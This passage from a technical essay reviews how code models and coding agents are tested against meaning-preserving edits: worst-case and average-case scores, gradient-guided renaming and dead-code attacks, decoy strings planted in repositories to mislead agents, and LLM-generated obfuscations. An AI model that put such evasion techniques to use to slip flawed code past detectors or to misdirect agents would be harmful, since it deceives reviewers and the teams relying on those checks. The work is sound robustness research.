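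One of the researchers and four PhD students then judged whether samples of these variants looked human-written. They rated every kind of edit fully plausible except added print statements, where they found 3.43% of cases only moderately plausible, mainly because the code had too many print statements. An author who wants to stay hidden may care more whether a reader would suspect a disguise, and the raters were not asked that.

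Each variant also contained only one kind of edit, but a determined author could combine several. The variants fooled DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate of the models, in 28.74% of cases. Quiring and colleagues searched for harmful sequences of edits and reduced an older system's accuracy from 88% to 1%. The systems are too different for a direct comparison, but the 28.74% figure probably understates what an author could achieve. It could also overstate the danger to a system that cleans up its input, because one of the most effective groups of edits consisted of removing comments and unused code and adding print statements.

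### Stress tests without an attacker

A test can be worth running even if no attacker would make its edits. If a detector changes its answer because of an unused variable, it is relying on something irrelevant, and its developers would want to know. Gilmer and colleagues agree that errors found by an artificial search are worth removing where possible, but suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

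Passing a stress test is weak evidence of security. Gilmer and colleagues examined the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to defeat it with small pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues made larger changes, but only to the background, so the digits stayed easy to read, and the defence failed on every picture. Likewise, a code model trained to ignore renaming might still fail to flag a flawed function written from scratch.

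Defences can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so developers need a rough estimate of how often attacks will happen. In one comparison of image classifiers that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A public project that accepts patches from strangers would probably expect more attacks than a company that screens only its own employees' code, so it could justify giving up more accuracy for robustness.

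## Picking the worst edit or a typical one

Two testers can apply the same edits to the same programs and still disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose they make ten variants of each of 100 programs and run two models on all 1,000 variants. Model A gets nine of the ten variants right for every program. Model B gets all ten right for 80 programs and all ten wrong for the other 20. A tester who counts correct answers will prefer A, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for B. If the other tester counts only the programs for which the model gets every variant right, B will come out ahead, with 80 programs to A's zero.

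Counting correct answers measures average-case robustness. Counting programs without a single failure measures worst-case robustness. To write both as formulas, let c(v) be 1 if the model answers variant v correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For n programs x₁ to xₙ, where S(x) is the perturbation set of program x,

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{v \in S(x_i)} c(v)$$

The minimum is 1 only if the model is right on every variant. For the average case, the tester also needs a probability distribution P(x) over the variants of each program:

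$$\text{average case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P(x_i)}\,[c(v)]$$

The expectation is the probability that the model is right on a variant drawn from P(x). In the example, each of the ten variants has probability 1/10.

The worst-case and average-case formulas use the same information about each program. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness at a single input as the probability that the classification stays the same under random noise. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one. Under the worst-case formula, a program with one failing variant in a million therefore counts the same as a program on which the model is always wrong.

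Different users need different scores. If the variants represent equally common programming styles, A gives more correct answers. If an attacker can try all ten variants before submitting one, they can make A fail on every program, while B still answers correctly on 80.

B's mistakes may also have nothing to do with the edits, since it fails the same 20 programs however they are written. Wang and colleagues isolate sensitivity to edits with a measure called Robust Drop, the share of its original success rate that a model loses in the worst case. Robust Drop is 0 for B if it solves the same 80 programs in their original form, and 100% for A if it solves all 100 originals.

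### Adding edits to the set

Now suppose that the variant A gets wrong is always an unnatural one, with a name like `q7x2k9d4`, and that the other nine are natural. Restricting the test to natural edits changes A's scores completely and B's not at all:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average case, all ten variants | 90% | 80% |
| Worst case, all ten variants | 0% | 80% |
| Average case, natural variants | 100% | 80% |
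| Worst case, natural variants | 100% | 80% |

Adding variants to a perturbation set can only lower the true worst-case score or leave it unchanged, because a program that already has a failing variant keeps it. The average can move either way. If the tester adds ten variants of each program and weights all 20 equally, model A's average rises from 90% to 95% if it gets all the new variants right and falls to 45% if it gets them all wrong. Its worst-case score stays at 0% in both cases.

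A tester can raise a model's average score by adding easy edits, without improving the model. Easy edits can't raise the worst-case score, but a single questionable edit can sharply lower it. For the same model and programs, a worst-case guarantee over a larger set of edits is always the stronger claim, whereas averages over different sets can't be ranked this way.

Even "equal weight" is ambiguous for code. Suppose the pricing function has 1,002 variants: 1,000 new names for `total`, the operand swap and the `while` loop. A model fails only on the `while` loop. Random sampling could mean giving every variant the same chance, which puts the model's average at 99.9%, or picking one of the three kinds of edit at random and then a variant of that kind, which puts it at 66.7%.

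The choice of programs also affects measured robustness. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that a worst-case measure over a whole test set is likely to change if the tester removes the worst example, and that an average depends on how the tester samples the examples.

### Scores between the two

Some published "worst-case" scores fall between the two formulas. For each kind of edit, Wang and colleagues draw s random variants of a prompt and give the model credit only if its code is correct for all s. They don't search for harmful variants, because searching takes more computation and makes it harder to keep the prompts natural.

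The result depends on s. If every draw is independent, A passes all s draws on a program with probability 0.9ˢ:

| Variants drawn per program | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 80% |
| 20 | 12% | 80% |

The score estimates the average case with one draw and approaches the worst case as the number of draws, s, grows. A leads with two draws and trails with three, so scores based on different values of s aren't comparable. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses five altered prompts per task and also counts the tasks on which the model succeeds for only some of the five. That count distinguishes a model that fails on one of the five prompts from a model that fails on all of them.

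Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead count an input as a failure only if the probability of a wrong answer exceeds a chosen level ρ. Worst-case training tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and they argue that a few rare changes cause most of this harm. In their experiments on small pictures from CIFAR-10, their training method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points on robustness to 99% of the allowed changes.

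Model A fails on exactly a tenth of each program's variants, so it scores 100% with a tolerance of 10% and 0% with a tolerance of 5%. Model B scores 80% with either. A tolerance makes sense for accidental edits, where a rare failure does little damage, but an attacker would look for exactly those rare failures. A tolerance also requires a distribution over variants, and it is ambiguous which variants should count as equally likely.

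### Searching through sequences of edits

With ten variants, a tester can try them all. Realistic sets are much too large for that, so testers search. Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined a k-adversary, which applies k transformations one after another and chooses them, along with details such as new names, to do as much harm as possible. If q is one such sequence, q(x) the program it produces, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, the adversary looks for

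$$\max_{q \in Q^k} L(q(x), y)$$

where Qᵏ contains every sequence of length k with every choice of details.

They split the search in two. First they apply the transformations without filling in the details, which gives a program sketch, a program with holes in it. Their task was to predict a function's name from its body. Adding dead code to the pricing function and then renaming a local variable would give this sketch:

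```python
def HIDDEN(items, tax):
    if False:
        HOLE1 = 0
    HOLE2 = 0
    for item in items:
        HOLE2 += item.price
    return HOLE2 + tax
```

Next they use the model's gradients to fill the holes. They put a placeholder in each hole and calculate how the loss would change if the placeholder became slightly more like each word in the model's vocabulary. They fill each hole with the word that has the largest predicted increase, using a different word for each hole. They repeat this for other sequences and keep the variant with the highest loss. Each hole gets only one such step, so the chosen word is a good guess at the most harmful one but may not be the worst.

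To see how much the search adds, they compared it with random words, one transformation at a time. The models were two small networks: seq2seq, which reads a program as a series of words, and code2seq, which reads paths through its syntax tree. On the original Java methods, seq2seq had an F1 of 37.8 and code2seq 41.4. These are the drops in points:

| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, optimised | code2seq, random | code2seq, optimised |
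|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the method in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The two remaining transformations, which rewrote true/false values and unrolled loops, never cost more than 0.7 points.

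These models date from 2020, so the figures are dated, but the gap between random and carefully chosen names is still instructive. The only hole in the try-catch edit is the name of the variable that holds the caught error. Choosing that name carefully instead of randomly raised seq2seq's drop from 2.5 points to 9.4. For local variables, the drop rose from 0.3 to 2.2. Testing only random names would have made renaming a local variable look almost harmless.

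The search also changes which edits look most dangerous. Dead code hurt seq2seq most when the words were random, but try-catch hurt it most when they were optimised. A tester who uses random trials to decide which edits deserve a thorough search could therefore drop the wrong ones.

### Why a failed search proves little

Finding a failing variant proves that the model can fail on that program, but a search may miss failing variants that exist. A worst-case score measured by searching is therefore an upper limit on the true score.

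Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments show how incomplete a search can be. They proved that finding the most harmful sequence is PSPACE-hard, so they could not expect to find an efficient method that always succeeds. Eight transformations applied five at a time give 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences. Trying ten random sequences per program lowered F1 from 37.8 to 29.7 on a seq2seq model they had trained to resist such edits, and trying 50 lowered it to 27.4. They describe the attack's strength as saturating, since the last ten sequences lowered F1 by only 0.2 points. But 50 sequences are 0.15% of the total, so this levelling off is weak evidence that no rare combination does much more harm.

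A better search can find more failures without any change to the model or the edits. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, noticed that the earlier attack optimised the new words but picked the places to edit at random. They optimised both, alternating between them. They also averaged the loss over many slightly shifted inputs, which smooths out small bumps where a search can get stuck. They attacked 2,800 Python functions whose names a seq2seq model had predicted perfectly, and measured the share of name words that became wrong:

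| Search method | One place edited | Up to five places edited |
|---|---|---|
| Random places, random words | 0% | 0% |
| Random places, optimised words (the earlier attack) | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Optimised places and words | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| The same, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

A tester using the earlier attack would have reported that about 80% of name words survive one edit, when the true figure was at most 70%. The zeros in the first row are surprising because Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that random words lowered a seq2seq model's F1 from 34.3 to 29.3 on the same collection of Python programs. The results may differ partly because Ramakrishnan's group kept the most harmful of eight random edits to each program, while Srikant and colleagues made a single random choice.

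Searches kept improving after that. *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports an attack significantly more effective than the best earlier ones, on models with and without defences. A worst-case score should therefore come with a description of the search, including how many variants it tried.

Random testing can't rule out a failing variant either. If a model gets 300 random variants of a program right, probably fewer than 1% of all variants fail, because with a higher failure rate the model would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. But with a vocabulary of 15,000 words, like the one Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, two variables can be renamed in about 225 million ways. An attacker needs only one variant that fails, and 1% of them would be more than two million.

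In limited cases, it is possible to prove that even the worst edit won't change a model's answer. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* describes a method that makes many copies of a program, changes random characters in 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the majority is large enough, the method can prove that changing up to a certain number of identifiers won't overturn it. In defect detection, this number averaged 1.63 identifiers per program. The vote also reduced the success rate of known attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%.

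The 9.74% describes only the attacks that the researchers tried, and a better attack could raise it. The 1.63 holds against every attack that only renames, but it covers only one or two names in a typical program. It doesn't cover rewritten loops or added code. It also applies to the voting system, which has to run the model many times for each answer.

### Random variants of whole repositories

Searching for the worst variant takes a lot of compute for coding agents, because the agent has to work through a whole repository to test each candidate. Mahmud and colleagues measured the average case instead. They designed VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for describing how to draw a variant at random. A VDL program can pick transformations or files at random, loop over them and rewrite the code it selects. Every run gives a different variant, and the program defines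 the distribution exactly.

Agents also behave randomly, so the same agent may fix an issue on one run and fail on the next. Mahmud and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. If p(C) is the probability that an agent resolves an issue in repository C, C₀ is the original repository and D is the distribution of variants, the degradation is

$$\Delta = p(C_0) - \mathbb{E}_{C \sim D}\,[p(C)]$$

Their experiment used one distribution, which they call untargeted because it isn't aimed at any particular weakness. To make a variant, the program

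- picks three of the 14 transformations at random;
- for each one, selects every file that the reference fix changes, and each other source file with a probability that it also draws at random;
- rewrites 70% of the places in those files where the transformation fits.

Two of the 14 edits add decoys: an unread string or an unreachable method that contains a term from the issue, so an agent that searches for the term also finds useless code. Each of these edits can use up to five terms and change only a limited number of files. Without the file limit, agents often noticed the edits and restored the original code.

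Untargeted edits can still be unlike those in real projects. The files selected for editing always include the code the agent has to fix, and about 40% of draws include at least one decoy transformation. Mahmud and colleagues class six of the 14 transformations as resembling developers' refactorings, but only about one draw in 18 consists entirely of these.

They tested 54 issues, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. Four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) each ran in two agent frameworks (the software around the model). One framework, mini-SWE agent, gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds many specialised tools. Each pairing of model and framework made 20 attempts at every original issue and one attempt at each of its 20 variants, for 17,280 runs in total.

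Running each variant only once may look careless, but it gives the most precise average for the money. With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate for an issue is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

Here σ² measures how much the success probability differs between variants, and ν measures the agent's randomness on a single variant. The variance is smallest when K = 1, the smallest possible value.

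The same design, with one run per variant, is nearly useless for finding the worst case. If an agent succeeds on 18 of 20 variants, it may have a 90% chance of success on each, or it may always fail on two, and single runs can't distinguish the two. A failed run also doesn't show that the edit was harmful. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every variant has an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20 runs, even if the edits have no effect.

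### What the agents lost

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark. Six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The same model in the same framework lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The ranking of the models by robustness varied across frameworks and benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust model in mini-SWE agent (a drop of 0.2 points) and the least robust in OpenCode (a drop of 5.2). Some of this variation may be chance, since ten of the 16 changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The edits hardly changed the ranking by success rate, which stayed the same in three of the four pairings of framework and benchmark. In the fourth, two models that had started 0.2 points apart swapped places. The edits would therefore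 hardly affect a choice based on success rates, but a choice based on the size of the drop could depend on the framework used.

Three of the 26 issues account for about two-thirds of the largest average drop, which was 6.7 points. On the other 23, the drop averaged only about 2.5 points. Success rates rose on some issues, and MiniMax in OpenCode succeeded 55 points more often on the variants of one issue than on the original. The 6.7-point average therefore describes hardly any individual issue, and a different selection of issues could easily have given another figure.

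The edits raised costs more consistently than they lowered success. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost more in all eight combinations, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 records of agent runs. In one, Opus searched for a term from the issue and was misled by the decoy strings. In another, MiniMax found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and undid it. The agent then worked on the original program, so runs like this make the measured drop in success too small.

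The statistical evidence is also weaker than expected from the number of runs. The significance tests rely on approximate intervals, which may be somewhat too narrow. Mahmud and colleagues also calculated a bound that is valid for any number of runs, but its margin of 7 to 8 points is wider than the largest drop, so they couldn't establish a drop in any combination by that standard. Still, six significant drops out of 16 are many more than chance would usually produce.

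### Who justifies the distribution

Mahmud and colleagues say that their statistical guarantees hold only for the distribution they sampled, not for the worst case or for the code an agent meets in practice. An adversary choosing among the same variants could cause at least the average drop. The drop a team would see from its own programmers' habits could be larger or smaller than that average.

The researchers fixed the settings in advance, mainly because each additional setting would have required 2,160 more runs per model and framework. This kept them from tuning the settings until the drop looked impressive, but it doesn't explain why a variant should combine three transformations instead of one, or rewrite 70% of the available places instead of 10%. They describe alternatives that would help, such as using only the refactorings or leaving the files that need fixing untouched, but they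 haven't run them.

Chen and colleagues had a specific reason for their choice of edits. They wanted to know whether agents benefit from having seen well-known repositories in training, so they changed whatever an agent might recognise. Like Mahmud and colleagues, they used mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified and averaged over random variants. Their drops of 6.0 to 14.4 points are much larger than the 1.25 points that Mahmud and colleagues' four models lost on average in that setting. The models and issues differ too, but most of the damage came from a kind of edit that the other study doesn't have, renaming throughout the repository. These are the drops in points:

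| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Names changed throughout the repository | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Definitions in a different order | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four together | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

GPT-5.1's drop would have been about 2.6 points if a tester had picked one of the four changes at random each time, and 7.4 points if the tester had always changed the names.

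Edits that test for memorisation need to make the code unfamiliar without making the task harder, even if no real team would rename everything in Django. Chen and colleagues' edits didn't reduce success on newer issues, which supports their choice, but that test covers only GPT-5.4-mini, which solved just 19 of the 110 issues with or without the edits.

Anyone whose claim relies on a distribution of edits must justify that distribution. A claim about programmers' different styles needs evidence of how common each style is. A stress test needs no such evidence, but its average has no meaning outside the test. A worst-case claim doesn't depend on how common the edits are, but whoever makes it must defend every edit in the set.

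An average is more useful if testers also report the result for each transformation, because readers can then reweight the results to match their own code. Suppose a model is right on 95% of renamed programs and 70% of programs with rewritten loops. A reader whose code differs mostly in names might weight these 90 to 10 and get 92.5%, while equal weights give 82.5%. Any weighting gives a figure between 70% and 95%. Reweighting works only for variants with a single edit, because edits can reinforce each other. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' tests, unrolling loops had no effect on seq2seq by itself but made other edits more harmful.

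## Edits that were never tested

A reader can reweight scores only for the kinds of edit that testers tried. Scores on programs with renamed identifiers or rewritten loops don't show how well a model will handle programs that use a different library for the same job.

Coverage is how much of the space of edits relevant to a claim has been tested, so it depends on the claim. A thousand random renamings cover "this detector ignores variable names" quite well, but they cover very little of "this detector ignores everything that doesn't affect security".

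Even a good sample of edit types gives only limited evidence about the rest. Suppose a tester drew 11 types at random from all those that matter, and none of them harmed the model. Up to 24% of all types could still be harmful, since at that rate all 11 draws would be harmless about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹). In practice, testers choose edit types for convenience, so they can't claim even this much.

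### Why the same edits keep appearing

Yefet and colleagues chose two edits, renaming variables and adding dead code. Both are safe without program analysis, and both suited their gradient-based search, which picks words from the model's vocabulary. Renaming a variable requires a new name, and so did their dead code, which was an unused variable. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop gives such a search no word to choose.

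These two edits could force a wrong answer up to 94% of the time, so testing two kinds of edit is enough to show that a model is fragile. But a model that withstands both may still fail on a third kind, so passing these tests doesn't show that it is robust.

Later researchers mostly kept to similar edits. Hort and colleagues found variable renaming in 25 of 28 publications, and Asgari and colleagues found some form of renaming in 86.5% of the studies they reviewed:

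| Kind of edit | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Renaming | 86.5% |
| Dead code | 64.5% |
| Control flow, such as `for` to `while` | 58% |
| Data, such as `8` to `2 * 4` | 50% |
| Small syntactic changes, such as `a += b` to `a = a + b` | 36% |
| Functions, such as reordering arguments | 24.5% |
| Library calls | 6% |
| Comments | 6% |

These figures come from the review's table, and those for data and comments differ by a few points in its text. The review lists 121 transformations, of which 27 add dead code and only three change library calls, all three for input and output in C and C++. The list contains nothing relevant to a Java or Python team that replaces one library with another.

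Asgari and colleagues say that renaming and dead-code insertion are popular because they are safe, easy and supported by existing tools. These edits also mislead models well because they let a tester insert words from a program with a different label. Asgari and colleagues warn that relying on these edits may hide weaknesses that appear only under more complex changes.

Coverage is also uneven across languages and tasks. Of the 45 studies, 33 used Java and 19 Python, but only five used JavaScript and one TypeScript. Clone detection and method naming each appeared in 29% of the studies, program repair in 4.5% and malware detection in 2%. The review's search ended in September 2024, so it missed recent work on coding agents.

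The habit began with small models but has continued since. *ConceptCoder* (2026), which trains language models to detect vulnerabilities, tests robustness by renaming variables and adding library calls as dead code. The new names and calls had appeared in the training data only in functions with the opposite label. The edits in *ConceptCoder* and the syntax edits in *SemRep* (2026) both come from the NatGen tool. Agreement between studies that share a tool is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all leave out the same edits.

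### Training on one edit, testing on another

Developers often try to make a model robust by training it on edited programs. If the model then does well on the same kind of edit, it may have learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general, or only changes of that kind. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish these two possibilities.

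They used six vulnerability detectors: UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Ten of their 11 transformations

- rename the function or its parameters, or reorder the parameters;
- insert white space, a comment, code that never runs, or code from the training set as a comment;
- remove all comments;
- move the function's code into a separate function, or add a call to a new function that returns nothing.

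The eleventh applies one of these ten to each function at random.

Let s(k, j) be a detector's score after training on functions with edit k and testing on functions with edit j, where 0 means no edit. For N transformations, the algorithm computes three average changes from the ordinary score s(0, 0):

$$\text{test only} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\,[s(0,k)-s(0,0)]$$

$$\text{same edit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\,[s(k,k)-s(0,0)]$$

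$$\text{different edits} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}\,[s(k,j)-s(0,0)]$$

With 11 transformations, the last average covers 110 pairings. Risse and Böhme ran the algorithm on Devign, where the six detectors' accuracy averaged 65.7% without edits, and on VulDeePecker, another set of C and C++ code, where their F1 averaged about 87. These are the changes in points:

| Training functions | Test functions | Accuracy on Devign | F1 on VulDeePecker |
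|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Edited | Same edit | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Different edit | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the matching edit recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit increased the losses by an average of 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

The 77.5% figure overstates the harm because it averages each detector's percentage change, so a detector that had lost almost nothing can dominate the average. CoTexT's loss, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. Measured in points, the average loss on VulDeePecker grew by about 37%, and the losses for GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa shrank slightly.

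Some of the extra loss may also come from training without any unedited functions, a simpler cause than overfitting to particular edits. Risse and Böhme define each transformation as applying to every training function, so none is left unedited. They also tried a milder version, in which each training function got a random edit from the set, other than the test edit. This recovered part of the loss. They had expected this because the set contains groups of similar edits, such as several that add comments, so the training data sometimes included edits like the omitted one.

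The edits also differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Randomly renaming the function or its parameters lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and adding a call to a new function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points. A test that used only random renaming, the most common edit in the field, would have made all six detectors look robust. Naturalness, as measured by cross-entropy, did not predict the loss of accuracy either. The only edit that made the code less predictable was renaming parameters, which was one of the least harmful.

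### Vulnerable functions and their patches

All 11 edits preserve the correct answer, so they can't test whether the detectors notice an edit that changes it. Risse and Böhme tested this separately with developers' own security patches. They collected 13,100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and the patched version of each. The functions come from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU.

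The six detectors, trained on ordinary data, averaged 43.4% accuracy on these pairs. A detector that gave both functions in every pair the same label would score exactly 50%. An average below 50% means that the detectors got both labels wrong, calling the vulnerable function safe and the patched one vulnerable, more often than they got both right.

Wrong labels can't explain this result. Risse and Böhme inspected 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 were and 23 were not. They could not decide on the other nine after ten minutes each. If a function never had a flaw, a perfect detector would call both it and its patched version safe, and the benchmark would mark one of the two answers wrong. Even if all nine undecided functions were also safe, a perfect detector would still score about 84%.

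Training on the pairs taught the detectors something about patches and raised their accuracy on the pairs to 59.8%. But it made them worse at the original task, and they scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test.

### Newer and larger models

Risse and Böhme's results are dated in terms of model size, since their largest detector has 222 million parameters. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) noted that earlier work on robust training had not been tried on large language models. It also found that even leading proprietary models' output predictions were unstable when the code was rewritten.

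Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, repeated part of Risse and Böhme's test on a far larger detector, built from two language models with 32 billion parameters each. One model writes queries that extract the lines relevant to a possible flaw, and the other judges those lines. The researchers took four of the 11 edits, one from each category that Risse and Böhme had used, and measured F1 on three datasets:

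| Edit | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| Comments removed | 80.8 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| Parameters renamed at random | 80.8 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| Unexecuted code inserted | 80.0 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| Code moved into a separate function | 82.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

Lekssays and colleagues describe the detector as robust. The results support this on FormAI, a collection of programs written by language models, but not on SVEN and PrimeVul, which come from real projects. On SVEN, random parameter names reduced the share of vulnerable functions it detected from 95% to 70%. On PrimeVul, unexecuted code reduced the number detected from 18 to 13, though the PrimeVul figures are less certain because that test had only 40 vulnerable functions.

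The test also covers less than its four edits suggest. Removing comments could not have changed any answer, because the extraction step discards comments. Testing one edit per category also assumes that edits in the same category do similar damage. Risse and Böhme's results contradict this. They class both added white space and an added function call as "statement insertion", but the white space had almost no effect, while the function call lowered one detector's score by 18.1 points.

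The larger detector did only slightly better on patches than the old detectors. Lekssays and colleagues collected 57 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, after the models' training data ends, and paired each with its patch. The detector was right 60.0% of the time.

None of this tests whether training on some edits helps with others. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) comes closer. Its models were trained on programs that each had one of six kinds of edit, including renaming, loop conversion and branch reversal, and were then tested on programs with all six applied in turn. They did better than the same models without this training. They also scored higher on C++ programs, by up to 3.77 points in classification and 5.84 in clone detection, although the edited training programs included no C or C++.

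These results show transfer to new combinations and to a new language, but none of the six kinds of edit was new. The paper says so, and limits its claim to those six kinds rather than extending it to all semantics-preserving edits.

### Transformations invented by a language model

If researchers keep choosing the same edits, a language model might suggest others. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five Python programs at a time and asked for a transformation unlike any it had already proposed. After collecting 20 transformations, they had it write 20 candidate programs to carry out each one. They ran the candidates on 1,000 programs with unit tests and, for each transformation, kept the candidate that most disrupted a clone detector while the edited programs still passed their tests.

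Finally, they searched for harmful combinations. At each of ten steps, the search applied every transformation to the five best variants so far, discarded results that failed the unit tests, and kept the five that the detector found least like the original. The distance between two programs is 1 minus the detector's estimate that they are clones, so a perfect detector would put every variant at 0. These are the average distances for the worst variant found:

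| Detector | Four familiar edits, from ReCode | The same four, by Auto-SPT | 20 versions of the same four | 20 new transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

The comparison that Hooda and colleagues emphasise, 0.947 against 0.243, combines the effect of more harmful versions of the same four edits with the effect of new transformations. The more harmful versions accounted for more than a third of the rise for CodeBERT, but nearly all of the rise for the other three detectors came from the new transformations. This wasn't because there were more options to choose from, since 20 versions of the old edits did much less damage than 20 new ones. A tester who had tried only the old edits would have reported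 that Arctic Embed was almost unaffected.

Hooda and colleagues also propose a way to measure how varied a set of transformations is. The diameter of a set T is the greatest distance that the detector sees between any two variants of a program, each made with k transformations from T. Diversity compares this with the average diameter after removing one transformation t:

$$\text{diversity}(T) = \frac{D_k(T)}{\text{average over } t \text{ of } D_k(T \setminus t)}$$

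Suppose a set of three transformations has a diameter of 0.8. Removing the loop rewrite reduces it to 0.4, but removing either of the others changes nothing. The average diameter after removing one transformation is therefore 0.67, and the diversity is 0.8/0.67, or 1.2. If every transformation had a near-duplicate in the set, removing any one would make little difference and the diversity would be close to 1. In the experiments, extra versions of the four old edits soon added little, while the new transformations still added something at 20.

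The paper also proves that the product of certain diversity values is an upper limit on how far k transformations can move a program. This limit rules nothing out, because the product is always at least 1 and a distance can't exceed 1. Each diversity value is at least 1 because removing a transformation never increases the diameter. The case for diverse sets therefore rests on the experiments.

Diversity is also a poor measure of coverage because it depends on what confuses one detector. A common edit that the detector handles well adds nothing to the diameter, but anyone claiming robustness to ordinary edits would need to include it.

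### Are the invented edits real-world edits?

Hooda and colleagues say their method can produce detectors that are robust to "real-world, adversarial code transformations". They motivate it with refactoring, automatic formatting, minification (shrinking code by removing spaces and shortening names) and compiler optimisation. The names of their transformations suggest something else, for example "Temporal State Inversion with Deferred Execution Queue". A rewrite of the pricing function in that spirit might be:

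```python
def total_price(items, tax):
    queue = [lambda t, p=item.price: t + p for item in items]
    total = 0
    while queue:
        total = queue.pop(0)(total)
    return total + tax
```

This version builds a list of small functions, one for each price, and runs them in order. It returns the right total, but no formatter would produce it and few programmers would accept it. Hooda and colleagues did not compare their rewrites with edits from real projects or ask developers to rate them. In their instructions to Gemini, they even call the program that applies a transformation "the obfuscator".

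"Adversarial" describes these rewrites more fairly than "real-world". A plagiarist or malware author might well use them, since the researchers estimate that a language model can now write the tools for less than $50. Contorted code therefore belongs in a test for that threat. But the results are weak evidence of how models would perform for a team that reformats its code.

The tools are also less dependable than handwritten ones for some edits. Gemini's renaming tool changed 760 of 1,000 programs without causing a test failure, compared with 989 for ReCode's. For the new transformations, this count ranged from 11 to 840. The counts don't show how many of the remaining programs a tool broke and how many it left unchanged.

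The training results also don't support the claim about robust detectors. Hooda and colleagues trained CodeBERT on only the four familiar edits. Training on ReCode's versions helped most against those same versions and only a little against the others. Training on Auto-SPT's versions of the same edits helped against both sets of versions, but only slightly against the 20 new transformations. This agrees with what Risse and Böhme found for a different task and language.

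### What a certified guarantee covers

A proof can cover edits that nobody has tested, but only the kinds of edits it addresses. The guarantee in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* covers changes to up to r names. It relies on a majority vote over copies of the program with most names altered.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a program has ten names, each copy leaves one of them intact, and 95% of copies give the right answer. An attacker who changes r names can affect only the copies whose intact name is one of those r, a share of r/10. Even if all of those copies then give the wrong answer, at least (95 − 10r)% of all copies are still right, which is a majority as long as r is 4 or less.

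In practice, the method estimates the shares from its sample, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. On average, the guarantee covered 1.63 of 6.55 names per program in defect detection and 2.39 of 8.20 in clone detection.

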